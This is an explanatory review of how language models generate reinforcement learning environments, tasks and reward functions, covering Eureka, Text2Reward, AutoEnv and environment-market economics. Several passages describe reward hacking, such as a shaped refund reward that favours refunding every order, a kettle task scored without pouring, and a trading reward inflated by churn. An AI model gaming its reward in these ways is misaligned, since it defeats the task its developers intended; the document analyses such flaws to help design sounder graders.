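# Automatic generation of reinforcement learning environments, tasks and graders by AI agents

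## What a training environment is and which parts are generated

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act, scoring the result, and making behaviour that scored well more likely. It doesn't need worked examples for the model to imitate, as supervised training does. Researchers long applied it mostly to games and simulated robots. Developers of large language models now also use it to improve their models at mathematics, programming and office work. This requires many problems, each with somewhere to attempt it and a way to score the attempt. People originally wrote all of this by hand. Since 2023 researchers have had language models write it, at first only the scoring code for robot simulators and later whole simulated applications with tasks and tests.

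The policy is the rule that picks the next action. For a language model, the policy is the neural network itself, and an action is a stretch of text, often a tool call. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the instruction to the last action. The reward is the number that training adjusts the policy to maximize. The environment is the world the policy acts in, usually a program that keeps track of a situation, accepts actions and returns a response.

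### The parts of an environment

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AutoEnv*, adopt a definition from the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto and write an environment as a tuple of six parts:

E = (S, A, T, R, Ω, τ)

In a small shop's order-tracking database, for example, one customer has three orders, numbered 1041, 1042 and 1043. The shop promised order 1042 for 3 March, but it arrived on 9 March. The other two arrived on time. The model has three tools: `list_orders` returns the customer's order numbers, prices and promised dates, `get_shipment` returns the delivery date of one order, and `issue_refund` pays back an amount on one order. The task is "refund the late order". The six parts are as follows.

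- S, the states: every possible content of the database, i.e. the orders, the shipments and any refunds already paid. This task starts from the state with three orders and no refunds.
- A, the actions: a call to any of the three tools with any arguments, or a written message to the customer.
- T, the transition function: what each action does to the state. `list_orders` and `get_shipment` only read, so the state stays as it was. `issue_refund` adds a row to the table of refunds, unless the order number does not exist, in which case it returns an error and changes nothing.
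- R, the reward function: 1 if the refunds table at the end holds the full price of order 1042 and nothing else, and 0 otherwise.
- Ω, the observation function: what the model gets to read after each action. It never receives the whole database, only the output of the tool it called. Since `list_orders` shows promised dates but no delivery dates, the model has to look up the shipments before it can know which order came late.
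- τ, the termination rule: the rollout ends when the model sends its message to the customer, or after twenty tool calls.

In a successful rollout, the model lists the orders, looks up the three shipments, refunds order 1042 and writes to the customer. A model that refunds the first order on the list and apologises scores 0.

Other definitions of an environment differ slightly. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey by Li, Jin and colleagues, replaces the termination rule in the tuple with a discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The placement of scoring matters more in practice. Zhang and colleagues put R inside the environment. In *Agent-World* (2026), a system from Renmin University of China and ByteDance, an environment is only a database and a set of tools, and each task has its own grader, meaning whatever turns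 an attempt into a score. That arrangement suits the shop, because the same database and tools could also serve the task "tell the customer when order 1043 arrived", which needs a different check. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers for the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI. They also describe a task as a prompt together with a grader, and warn that usage varies. They report that a simulated spreadsheet program may support hundreds of tasks, while a programming environment often holds just one.

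### Sparse rewards, shaped rewards and the fitness function

The refund reward is sparse. The model receives one number at the very end, and that number is 0 for almost everything an untrained model might try. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual reason this makes learning hard, which is that the signal is both rare and late. A policy that never happens to issue the correct refund gets no signal that one exists. A shaped reward adds credit for intermediate steps. For the shop, it might give 0.1 the first time the model lists the orders, 0.2 the first time it looks at the shipment of order 1042, and 0.7 for the correct refund. In robotics, where most of the early work took place, a shaped reward typically sums several terms that change at every instant, such as how far the fingertips are from an object and how close the object is to its target angle.

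Shaping is easy to get wrong. Suppose the designer treats every refund as progress and gives half a point for each one, plus a full point if order 1042 is among those refunded. Refunding only order 1042, as intended, scores 1.5, but refunding all three orders scores 2.5, so training will push the policy towards refunding all three. Scoring well without doing what the task was meant to require is called reward hacking. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection*, report a similar problem with language models. Scoring each step gives denser guidance than scoring only the outcome, but it also lets trivial patterns receive high rewards, and training on outcome scores tends to be more stable.

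The designer therefore needs a second measure that says whether a policy is any good, whatever reward produced it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, state this formally, using a definition of the "reward design problem" that dates from 2010. Let M be the world (states, actions and transitions), R a candidate reward function, and A_M(R) the policy that comes out when a learning algorithm trains on R in that world. The fitness function F gives any finished policy a score for true success. The designer looks for the R that makes

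F(A_M(R))

as large as possible. F is a function of the policy, and the designer can consult it only by handing over a trained policy and reading off the result, so every candidate reward costs a training run. In the shop, F could be the share of test customers for whom the late order, and no other, ends up refunded. The half-point reward then produces a policy with a reward of 2.5 and a fitness of 0. The carefully shaped one produces a policy whose reward can never exceed 1.0 and whose fitness may be close to 1. Comparing the two rewards with each other would select the wrong one.

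On the robot benchmarks that Ma and colleagues used, people had already written the success measure F for every task. Designing the reward function R was the laborious part. They cite a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% called their own designs sub-optimal. For language-model agents, F and R are often the same function. The test script or rubric that produces the training reward is then also the only measure of success for that task, so nothing in the training run will reveal whether it is wrong.

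### How a group of rollouts becomes an update

Scores alone do not change a model. Agent-World and *State2State* (2026), another system for training language-model agents, both use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) for this step. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to predict how well an attempt ought to go, and then asks whether the attempt did better or worse than predicted. GRPO does without the second network. It runs the same task several times and compares the rollouts with one another. Each rollout i gets an advantage

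Â_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

where r_i is its reward, μ the mean reward of the group and σ the standard deviation. Li and colleagues add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

If two of eight rollouts of the refund task succeed (eight is the group size in Agent-World), the rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a population standard deviation of 0.433. Each rollout gets its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, which is (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 for a success and (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58 for a failure. The update then makes the text of the successful rollouts more probable and the text of the failed ones less probable. A clipping rule limits how far a single update can move the probabilities, and Agent-World adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference model.

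This has two consequences for people who build tasks. First, every action in a rollout gets the same advantage, so if a failed attempt correctly looks up all three shipments and then refunds the wrong order, the correct lookups get −0.58 too. Second, rarer outcomes get larger advantages, whether positive or negative. With one success in eight attempts, the success gets +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. With seven successes, each success gets +0.38 and the failure gets −2.65.

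If all eight rollouts succeed, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *F-GRPO* (2026) calls this "zero learning signal". State2State addresses this with dynamic sampling, which runs more groups than the update needs and keeps only those with mixed results, though the discarded rollouts still use computation.

Difficulty therefore determines whether a task is useful. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to pass a task at least 2 or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 rollouts. Group size explains these thresholds. At a pass rate of 2%, every attempt fails about 85% of the time in a group of eight, but only about 27% of the time in a group of 64. One interviewee also suggested discarding a task once the model passes it around 70% of the time. As the model improves, tasks that were too hard become learnable and tasks that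 used to separate good attempts from bad ones stop doing so, so a fixed stock of tasks becomes less useful and needs continual replacement.

### What human-built environments cost and who buys them

Most public price figures come from interviews, often with people who sell environments, so they are better read as orders of magnitude. Barber and Denain's interviewees put a single task at $200 to $2,000. One founder said that $20,000 was possible but rare; such prices are for especially complex software engineering tasks. As for the environments themselves, a working copy of a website costs about $20,000, according to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that a faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack can cost about $300,000. Contracts often run to six or seven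 figures a quarter, and two founders independently said that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one.

At those task prices, paying people to write the 5,000 generated tasks that Agent-World used for reinforcement learning would have cost between $1 million and $10 million, if we generously assume that the quality is comparable. Zhang and colleagues report an average cost of $4.12 per generated environment in AutoEnv. That is far less than $20,000, but these environments are text-based worlds of around 470 lines of code, not copies of commercial software.

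The main buyers of environments are large AI developers. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies and that OpenAI uses fewer vendors but spends more on data overall, including on hundreds of copied websites for its ChatGPT Agent. At Google DeepMind, individual research teams drive the purchases. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. That amount would be small compared with the roughly $19 billion projected for OpenAI's research computing in 2026.

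Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments in January 2026, nearly all of them young, with fewer than twenty employees and one to three customers. Older data firms compete with them and have begun to buy them. Riley (2026) reported one such purchase in July, in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*. Relaying The Information, 茄子 (2026) reports in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* that Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, that about 91% of it came from developers of foundation models, and that about two thirds of revenue goes to the contractors who do the work. These figures cover all of Mercor's data business, of which environments are one part.

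American vendors also sell data to Chinese developers. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* estimates these sales at roughly half a billion dollars, of which environments are again only a share. Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu* gives about $500 million a year for the six largest Chinese labs. ChinaTalk draws on Forbes for other figures, so both numbers may well come from the same estimate.

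Saving money on tasks is only part of the reason to automate. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates the cost of training on a task once it has been made: 64 rollouts of 500,000 tokens at $15 per million tokens cost $480, so using the task five times costs $2,400. On those figures, a generator that produced tasks for free would cut the combined cost of making and training on a task by 8% for a $200 task and 45% for a $2,000 one. With rollouts a tenth as long, the savings would be 45% and 89%. Mechanize extrapolated the 500,000-token figure from the growth of transcript lengths, and it sells environments, so it has an interest in concluding that cheap tasks are a false economy. But at either rollout length, a poor task wastes the compute used to train on it, however little the task cost to make.

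The stronger motive for automatic generation seems to be supply. Barber and Denain's interviewees said the main bottleneck was making more tasks without lowering their quality. One founder said that managing experts and checking their work is harder than finding them. A researcher wondered how buyers could be sure that contractors were not using language models themselves, which suggests that some tasks sold as human-built are already partly machine-generated.

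### What four systems generate

Systems described as "automatic" divide the work between people and models very differently. In Eureka and Text2Reward, a language model writes only the reward function. People built the simulator and decide what counts as success, either through a benchmark's metric or, for some of Text2Reward's tasks, by watching videos of the result. In AutoEnv and Agent-World, the generator writes both the world and the scoring, so the same mistake about a task can affect both. In all four, people design the pipeline, the prompts and the training set-up.

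| System | What models generate | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka, by Ma and colleagues | Code for the reward function | Simulator, task description, fitness function |
| Text2Reward, by Xie and colleagues | Code for a shaped reward function | Simulator, a compact description of it in Python, the instruction, helper functions; optionally example rewards and feedback on videos |
| AutoEnv, by Zhang and colleagues | Most themes, the rules, code for all six parts of the tuple, levels, validators | Review and revision of 25 of the 100 themes; the final choice of 36 environments |
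| *Agent-World* | Databases compiled from the web, tools and their unit tests, tasks, answers, rubrics and checking scripts | Source documents for the themes (tool specifications, product requirements); the 20 top-level category labels |

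## How Eureka and Text2Reward write reward functions

A hand-written reward function for a robot can be long. *DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024) describes one for opening a cabinet door that has more than 100 lines, ten candidate terms and many constants to tune. In 2023 three research groups had language models write such programs instead. In L2R, the earliest of the three systems, the model only fills in a template, while in Text2Reward and Eureka it writes free-form code. These two differ mainly in how they judge the result. Text2Reward relies on a person who watches videos of the trained robot, while Eureka searches automatically for reward functions that score well on a numerical measure of success.

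In Eureka's version of the reward design problem, the generator receives the environment's code and a short task description, such as "to open the cabinet door". It must write code for a reward function R that maximises F(A_M(R)), the score of the policy trained with R. Computing each score requires a training run, so the search alternates between writing reward functions and training policies with them.

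### Filling in a template

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, the L2R paper, fix the form of the reward in advance as a weighted sum:

R(s, a) = −Σᵢ wᵢ · nᵢ(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ))

Each rᵢ measures how far a quantity is from its target, and nᵢ turns that gap into a penalty. For "raise your body", the gap is h − ψ, the robot's height minus the desired height. People write the terms, and the language model sets the targets ψ and the weights w. A planner called MuJoCo MPC then searches for actions that lower the total penalty, without training a policy.

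A template can only express behaviour that its terms cover. Eureka and Text2Reward both used L2R as a baseline, after adapting it so that a policy could train on its rewards. In Eureka's version, the whole reward for a running humanoid consisted of three calls, for a torso height of 1.1, a speed of 3.6 and a heading error of zero. The resulting policy did no better than one trained directly on the success measure. This version had one advantage over the original L2R, because its terms came from the human-written rewards where possible. But it gave every term the same weight, whereas the original lets the model set the weights, so the comparison may understate what L2R could do.

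Xie and colleagues removed every if-else statement from expert-written rewards for six tasks in the robot benchmark ManiSkill2, which left a plain sum of the experts' own terms. The stripped rewards did about as well as Text2Reward's on three simple tasks (lifting a cube, moving a cube to a marked position and turning a tap), but failed on the three harder ones. Since experts had written the terms, the missing conditions must have caused the failures. For example, a reward for opening a cabinet should give credit for pulling only once the gripper is at the handle, and a fixed sum cannot express that.

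### Eureka's search

One run of Eureka goes through these steps:

1. A script cuts out the part of the simulator's source code that defines the observable variables, such as the positions of the fingertips, and adds the task description. The prompt contains no example rewards. It only gives general tips, e.g. to squash each term into a fixed range and to return every term separately as well as the total.
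2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions independently of one another. Some of them crash. Even if half did, the chance that all 16 crash would be 1 in 65,536, and in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran.
3. PPO trains one policy on each working candidate, and F scores each policy.
4. For the best candidate, a script lists the value of every reward term, and of F, at ten points during training. Ma and colleagues call this summary reward reflection. It comes with rules of thumb: if success stays near zero, rewrite everything; if a term barely moves, rescale, rewrite or drop it; if one term dwarfs the others, rescale it.
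5. GPT-4 receives the best reward and its summary, and writes 16 new versions. The prompt drops all earlier rounds.

Each Eureka run lasts five iterations. Ma and colleagues made five independent runs per task and reported the best, so one task could take up to 400 training runs. They compared the result with a single human-written reward. This much training was practical because the simulator, Isaac Gym, runs on GPUs and speeds up training by up to 1,000 times. One Eureka run took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 GPUs.

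Eureka gives GPT-4 a term-by-term summary because the score F alone doesn't show what to change. A robot could score 3.8 because it ignores one term or because it cannot satisfy another. In one humanoid example, the speed term had grown from 1 to about 204 during training, while the upright posture term had stayed at about 3.3. GPT-4 identified that the posture term had hardly changed, rescaled both terms and added a penalty for energy use. At the same speed and posture, the new terms would be worth roughly 2.9 and 1.1, so posture would go from a negligible share of the reward to a substantial one. The score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

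### One edit to a robot hand's reward

A second example shows how loosely the generator's reasoning can be connected to the outcome. The Shadow Hand, a simulated five-fingered hand, has to turn an object to a target orientation, and F counts consecutive successes. GPT-4's first reward had a single term:

rotation reward = exp(−20 · d), with d = |q·g − 1| / 2

Here q and g are quaternions, sets of four numbers that describe the orientation of the object and of the target. If the two sets are identical, q·g is 1, d is 0 and the reward is 1. During training, this term jumped from 0.03 to 0.31 by the second checkpoint and then stayed between 0.30 and 0.34, while F climbed to 9.29. GPT-4 judged the term mostly adequate and added a penalty meant to discourage fast spinning, where v is the object's angular velocity:

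penalty = exp(−10 · (v − 5)) if v > 5, otherwise 0

new reward = rotation reward − penalty

The next policy scored 10.43. But the penalty does the opposite of what GPT-4 wrote in its explanation. It is largest just above the threshold and shrinks as the object spins faster, from about 0.90 at a speed of 5.01 to 0.37 at 5.1 and 0.00005 at 6, so very fast spinning is barely penalized. The score may have risen by chance, since each intermediate reward gets only one training run, or the penalty may have helped for some other reason. The search has no step that checks explanations, and it keeps whatever code scores well on F.

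### What Eureka achieved

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with 10 robots, from a cart balancing a pole to a pair of Shadow Hands. Nine of the tasks come from Isaac Gym and 20 from Dexterity, a benchmark of two-handed manipulation. The team compared Eureka's rewards with those written by the benchmarks' developers. Eureka matched or beat these on all nine Isaac tasks and 15 of the 20 Dexterity tasks, or 83% overall. The abstract says that Eureka "outperforms" human experts on 83% of the tasks, a figure that evidently includes ties.

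The other headline figure, an average gain of 52%, is in units of a normalised score:

(Eureka − sparse) / |human − sparse|

"Sparse" is the result of training directly on F. A score of 0 means the generated reward did no better than Sparse, and 1 means it equalled the human reward. Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging. One reward for opening a cabinet scored 11.98 and would otherwise have dominated the average. The lower limit favours Eureka, because a reward that did worse than the sparse one counts as 0 instead of a negative number.

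Two ablations, each removing one part of the system to see what it contributes, support the design. When the feedback was only F, without the term-by-term summary, the average normalised score on the Isaac tasks fell by 28.6%, and by much more on the more complex robots. To test the evolutionary part, Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 write 32 first attempts with no feedback and compared the best of them with the result of two iterations of 16. The two iterations did better on both benchmarks. The comparison is fair in that both sides had 32 candidates, but a full run has 80, and the test doesn't show how 80 first attempts would have done.

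Eureka performed worse with GPT-3.5 than with GPT-4, but still matched or outperformed the human-written rewards on most Isaac tasks. It also worked in another simulator, MuJoCo, where a humanoid trained on Eureka's reward reached a forward speed of 7.68, compared with 5.92 for the official reward.

To test whether Eureka's rewards were just rewritten versions of human ones that GPT-4 had seen, Ma and colleagues computed both rewards on every step of a training run and measured their correlation. Most of Eureka's successful rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones, and the correlation tended to fall as tasks got harder. A few correlated negatively with the human rewards and still did much better than them. Ma and colleagues conclude that Eureka can find design principles that run counter to human intuition.

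At least one of their examples, another Shadow Hand reward with a correlation of −0.26 and a normalised score of 1.45, looks more like an accident. According to a comment in the code, one line keeps a distance between 0 and 1, but it doesn't, and the rotation term is therefore largest when q is the negative of g. Because a quaternion and its negative describe the same orientation, the mistaken formula happens to give the correct orientation the highest reward. A person reviewing the code would probably have rejected it, but the search kept it because the policy worked. This is a strength of searching with F, and also a reason not to read too much insight into the winning code.

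In Eureka's best-known result, a simulated Shadow Hand learned to spin a pen through its fingers for many cycles in a row, a task with no human-written reward for comparison. Training took two stages. Eureka first wrote a reward for turning the pen to random orientations, and a policy trained on it. The policy then continued training with the same reward on the sequence of orientations that makes up a spin. Policies given only the first stage or only the second could not complete a single cycle. The order of tasks, which people had chosen, was therefore as necessary as the reward.

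### Text2Reward and its human critic

Text2Reward uses human feedback instead of automatic search. The generator writes a reward function, a policy trains on it, and if the result is disappointing, a person describes what went wrong.

Before Text2Reward can write a reward function, somebody who knows the simulator has to describe it as a set of Python classes. In the cube-stacking task, for example, `self.cubeA.pose` gives the position and orientation of a cube, and `self.robot.check_grasp(self.cubeA)` returns whether the gripper is holding it. The prompt also lists useful library functions. In the "few-shot" setting, but not the "zero-shot" one, it includes a worked example, which Text2Reward finds by comparing the new instruction with those in a library of verified rewards. An interpreter then runs the code that GPT-4 writes and returns any error message to GPT-4 for repair. Xie and colleagues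 checked 100 rewards from each setting before repair, and 87% of the zero-shot and 90% of the few-shot ones ran correctly. The most common mistake was using an attribute that belonged to a different class. Repair brought the error rate close to zero.

Text2Reward compared its generated rewards with expert-written ones on 17 manipulation tasks from the ManiSkill2 and MetaWorld benchmarks. On 13 tasks, policies trained on the generated rewards had success rates and learning speeds similar to or better than those trained on the expert rewards. On four tasks, they beat the expert reward on either success rate or learning speed. Two of the policies also worked on a real robot arm, which picked up and stacked cubes.

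The worked example helped on tasks with clear stages, because GPT-4 copied its use of conditions such as "approach, then grasp, then lift", whereas the zero-shot code added all the reward terms together. However, the zero-shot reward did better at turning a tap, because it allowed the gripper to push from one side.

The few-shot setting also uses more human expertise than the term "generated" suggests. On the task of pushing a chair to a marked position, zero-shot generation failed and few-shot generation succeeded reliably. The successful reward shares several constants and a formula with the expert's reward for the same task: a weight of 0.000001 on the size of the action, a weight of 0.2 on the chair's tilt, speed limits of 0.1 and 0.2, and the formula for keeping the chair still. Xie and colleagues had removed the task's own expert code from the library, so GPT-4 probably took these numbers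 from the expert reward for a related task. Reusing human work this way is sensible, but it makes the result weaker evidence that a model can design such a reward by itself.

Cube stacking shows how human feedback can improve a reward. The initial reward gave up to 1 point for being near cube A, 1 for holding it and up to 1 for having it in the right place above cube B, so a robot that held the cube in place collected about 3 points at every step. Letting go earned 5 points if the cube stayed put, but at most 1 if it moved. The trained robot stacked the cube and kept holding it. The human critic wrote that it should release the cube after stacking it, and GPT-4 revised the reward to subtract 3 points for holding a cube that was already in place, so holding on earned roughly nothing. The robot then succeeded sometimes, and a second comment asked for a denser reward to make it more reliable.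 In the few-shot setting, these two rounds of feedback raised the success rate from zero to almost 100%. Rewards that started out worse, such as the zero-shot ones, improved less.

The critic sees only the video and the learning curve, so in principle anyone could do this job, but in these experiments the researchers did it themselves. They also judged six locomotion behaviours that had no expert reward or success measure, such as a one-legged robot doing flips and a four-legged one waving a leg. They watched 100 attempts at each and counted between 94% and 100% as successes. Their strictness is hard to assess. The main term in the back flip reward depends on the absolute speed at which the foot joint rotates, so it is the same for rotation in either direction, yet all 100 attempts counted as back flips.

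GPT-4 was the best model for writing reward functions in 2023. On MetaWorld, rewards from the open models Llama 2 and Code Llama mostly led to lower and less stable success rates than those from GPT-4.

### How much depends on the fitness function

Eureka's search uses the human-written F to choose every winner, so the quality of F limits the quality of everything else. The fitness functions in Ma and colleagues' benchmarks are mostly one-line conditions. A cabinet counts as open if its position variable exceeds 0.39. Pouring water from a kettle into a bucket counts as a success if the kettle's spout is within 0.05 units of the bucket, whether or not any water is poured. Eureka achieved one of its most striking results on this task, where a single round of revising the human-written reward raised the success rate from 0.11 to 0.91. This means the robot became much better at bringing the spout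 to the bucket, which is all the success rate measures.

The kettle example comes from an experiment in which Eureka started from human-written rewards for several tasks. It improved on every one of these rewards, whether good or bad, and also did better than when it started from scratch. Ma and colleagues suggest that people are good at knowing which variables matter but less good at combining them into a formula. This fits the kettle example, where GPT-4 kept the human designer's variables and mostly changed the scales and weights.

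F can also make up for a bad task description. Four of the Dexterity tasks involve double doors, and their official descriptions, which Ma and colleagues gave to GPT-4 word for word, seem to be reversed. The description for one "DoorOpen" task says to close an open door, but F counts a success when the door handles are more than 0.5 apart, which suggests an open door. A generator that followed the description would reward the opposite of what F measures. Eureka's feedback would show success stuck at zero, and Eureka prompts GPT-4 to rewrite the whole reward in that case. A system that used only the text could not detect the mismatch.

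At other times F is precise but still doesn't measure what people want. For the running humanoid, F is forward speed. Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic feedback with a person's plain comments and used one reward function per round. The first policy moved in forward squat jumps. After one comment it walked like a duck, and after the next it hopped on one foot. While fixing the hopping, GPT-4 dropped an earlier penalty for a low torso, and the person had to ask for it again. Ma and colleagues showed 20 students videos of the final runner and the one from the ordinary search. A large majority preferred the runner trained with human comments, although it was a bit slower and so would have scored lower on F.

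### Searching without a given measure of success

Some applications have a natural F. *LLM-Driven Automated Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing in LEO Satellite Networks* (2026), for example, uses Eureka's definition of the problem and takes F from the network's simulated performance. Where no such number exists, researchers have tried using models to supply the judgement as well.

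*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) does this for a racing video game. (The first author is Michel Ma, not the Yecheng Jason Ma who led the work on Eureka.) "Win races while maintaining good sportsmanship" is easy for a person to recognise but hard to write as a formula. Training a production-quality racing agent also takes about ten days on one A100 GPU and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles, so 400 full training runs per task are infeasible.

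Their loop therefore screens rewards before training on them. GPT-4o writes a batch of candidates, and each candidate has to rank pairs of driving clips from earlier rounds, for which the system has already stored a preference. If D is the set of stored comparisons and P the number on which the candidate agrees, its alignment score is

σ = (2P − |D|) / |D|

A candidate that agrees with eight of ten comparisons scores (16 − 10) / 10 = 0.6. One that agrees with all of them scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0. Only the highest-scoring candidates go on to training, which lasts a fifth of the usual length. GPT-4.1, which can process video, then compares the trained drivers two at a time, and the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical method, turns the results into a ranking. Finally, a person comments on the winner, and the comment is added to the next prompt.

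Michel Ma and colleagues report agents competitive with GT Sophy, Sony's superhuman racing agent, whose reward took experts a long time to design. They tested this with one car on one track. One of the authors commented in each round, so the method still needed expert judgement, though of only one agent per round. GPT-4o saw only a list of the game's variables, not its source code, and the team acknowledges putting effort beforehand into naming and commenting these variables properly.

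Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, remove the person as well. Their system, LEARN-Opt, needs only a plain-language description of the robot and the goal, without F or source code. Language models write candidate rewards, and the system trains policies on them and records the raw states and actions. Models then write performance metrics from the description, apply them to the recordings, and rank the candidates. Cardenoso and Caarls report results comparable to or better than Eureka's. Because they built the competing system, this is not an independent replication of Eureka, but it suggests that a hand-written F wasn't necessary for their control tasks.

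Because the rewards and the metrics come from the same description, an error in that description, such as the swapped door tasks, would affect both, and the policy that did the wrong thing best would score highest. This risk is small for balancing a pole. It is larger for tasks where success is harder to describe, which are also the tasks where people would most like to do without F.

Cardenoso and Caarls also found that the average candidate fails. The system produces good rewards only if it runs several times and keeps the best. Ma and colleagues likewise report the best of five runs for Eureka, and the Gran Turismo team reports results for all ten runs, the best five and the single best. A user who can run the system only once should expect worse results than the published ones.

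The choice of model seems to matter less than it did in 2023. Given enough attempts, LEARN-Opt used low-cost models to find rewards that matched or beat those from larger models. If low-cost models can sometimes write a good reward, the difficulty becomes recognising it rather than writing it, which again requires F or a substitute.

### Dividing the task into stages

To reduce this search, others have split the task into subtasks. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) argues that Eureka needs extensive search, and Text2Reward needs human feedback, because both write one reward for a whole task. It also argues that rewards are easier to write for short, simple subtasks. The test with the if-else statements is consistent with this, since conditions divide a reward into stages.

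Stages can even replace most of the reward code. In Mu and colleagues' system no language model is involved. A person writes a yes-or-no test for each stage, and for the cabinet door two are enough: whether the robot has grasped the handle and whether the door is open far enough. For every stage k, a small neural network Dₖ learns to tell attempts that got past the stage from attempts that did not. The reward in state s′ is then

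R(s′) = k + ⅓ · tanh(Dₖ(s′))

The tanh function keeps the second part between −⅓ and ⅓, so rewards lie between 0.67 and 1.33 in stage 1 and between 1.67 and 2.33 in stage 2. Reaching the next stage therefore always gives a higher reward than doing well in the current one. The learned reward could be reused for cabinets, taps and objects that it had not seen in training, and on some tasks it was about as good as a human-written one. But it is a neural network that users cannot read or edit, whereas anyone who reads the code can see the faulty penalty in the Shadow Hand example.

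*SCALAR* (2026) has the language model specify complete skills by stating what must be true before each skill starts, what must be true when it ends, and how one skill leads to another. The robot then learns each skill through reinforcement learning. This gives the model a larger role than writing a reward, because it decides what the intermediate tasks are, but people still provide the world in which the robot learns them.

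## Environments written as programs or simulated by a language model

Language models can also program the environment itself, either from an idea or by rewriting an existing simulator that runs too slowly. Some researchers skip the program and have a language model generate the environment's response to every action.

### From a theme to a running world

AutoEnv starts from a theme, which may be only a few sentences long. A language model (Claude Sonnet 4 in the experiments) expands the theme into a description of the goals, rules, state variables and rewards, then converts that description into a specification in YAML, a text format for structured data. Coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run commands, read the specification and write the program.

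Zhang and colleagues split the program into three layers. BaseEnv keeps the full state and applies the rules, so it covers S, A, T, R and τ from the six-part definition. ObsEnv adds the observation function Ω, which determines how much of the state the player learns. SkinEnv turns the observation into text or an image. Because the layers are separate, a designer can hide part of a map or draw it differently without changing the rules.

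One theme became a game of Connect Four, in which two players take turns dropping discs into a grid and the first to line up four wins. Its specification contains these entries:

| Entry | Content for Connect Four | Part of the program |
|---|---|---|
| State | A grid of 6 rows and 7 columns, whose turn it is, the winner, the number of moves | BaseEnv |
| Transition | One action: drop a disc into a column from 0 to 6 | BaseEnv |
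| Reward | 1 for a win, 0 for a loss or for running out of time | BaseEnv |
| Termination | Somebody has won, the game is over, or 40 steps have passed | BaseEnv |
| Observation | The whole board, the opponent's last move, the move count and the step limit | ObsEnv |
| Skin | A text display with 1 for the player's discs, 2 for the opponent's and 0 for empty cells | SkinEnv |
| Generator | An empty board, the player to move first, an opponent that looks one move ahead | Level generator |

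The coding agents turned this into Python. The opponent in their program takes a winning move if it has one, otherwise blocks the player's winning move, and otherwise picks a column at random. Each step of the environment includes the player's move and the opponent's reply.

The agents also write a level generator, which produces starting states, and a validator, which checks each level and estimates the highest reward it allows. For Connect Four, the validator checks for a board of the right size, a free column, steps left to play, and disc counts for the two players that differ by at most one. These conditions always hold because the generator starts every level with an empty board. According to the specification, the levels differ only in the random seed and in how often the opponent plays at random, so they are nearly the same task and their number overstates the variety.

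AutoEnv first runs a script that imports the program, resets it, takes a few steps and calls the generator and the validator. If something crashes, the coding agents receive the error message and edit the code, up to 40 times. This self-repair loop catches code that doesn't run, but it wouldn't catch a Connect Four game that runs and overlooks diagonal wins. This is one reason AutoEnv has further verification stages.

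Connect Four is an easy theme because its rules are common knowledge. The draft theme for a world called Dream Sequence Navigation mentioned strange rooms, weird physics and a portal, but gave hardly any rules for them. After a human reviewer pointed out the gaps, a language model rewrote it with five actions, a limit of 40 steps and definite rules, such as the red and blue doors swapping destinations in rooms with anti-gravity. The revised version is still inconsistent, because every room has at least one door, yet entering a room without exits ends the game.

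### Scores on AutoEnv-36

Zhang and colleagues selected 36 of the environments that passed their checks and named the collection AutoEnv-36. It has 358 levels. Half of the environments give a single reward at the end, and the other half add up points along the way. In 21 of the 36, the agent sees only part of the state.

To compare worlds with different point systems, they divide the reward by the validator's estimate of the maximum:

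normalised score = reward obtained / estimated maximum reward

Seven models from 2024 and 2025 averaged between 12% (GPT-4o-mini) and 49% (o3). On Connect Four alone, they ranged from 10% (GPT-4o-mini) to 90% (GPT-5). The collection therefore separated strong models from weak ones at the time.

The denominator is only an estimate of the maximum, however, and GPT-5 scored 139% on a trading game called InterDimension. The reward in this game adds up every increase in profit and ignores later losses. A trader who gains 10 and then loses 10, five times over, ends up no richer but is credited with a profit of 50. Zhang and colleagues attribute the score to a cautious estimate of the maximum and say it is not a bug. But the reward, like the half-point reward in the shop, does not match the stated objective, which is to maximize total profit. This has little effect on the benchmark results, since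 InterDimension adds only about 2.6 points to GPT-5's average, but training on this reward would push a policy towards trading back and forth.

### What AutoEnv's experiments trained

Most of the learning experiments on AutoEnv-36 do not change the model's weights. Instead, Claude Sonnet 4 reads transcripts of an agent's attempts and rewrites either the agent's prompt or its code, for up to ten rounds. It can use the transcripts to infer the environment's rules or to diagnose the agent's mistakes. The system keeps either the version with the highest reward or every version that offers a good trade-off between reward and cost. Combining these three choices gives eight methods.

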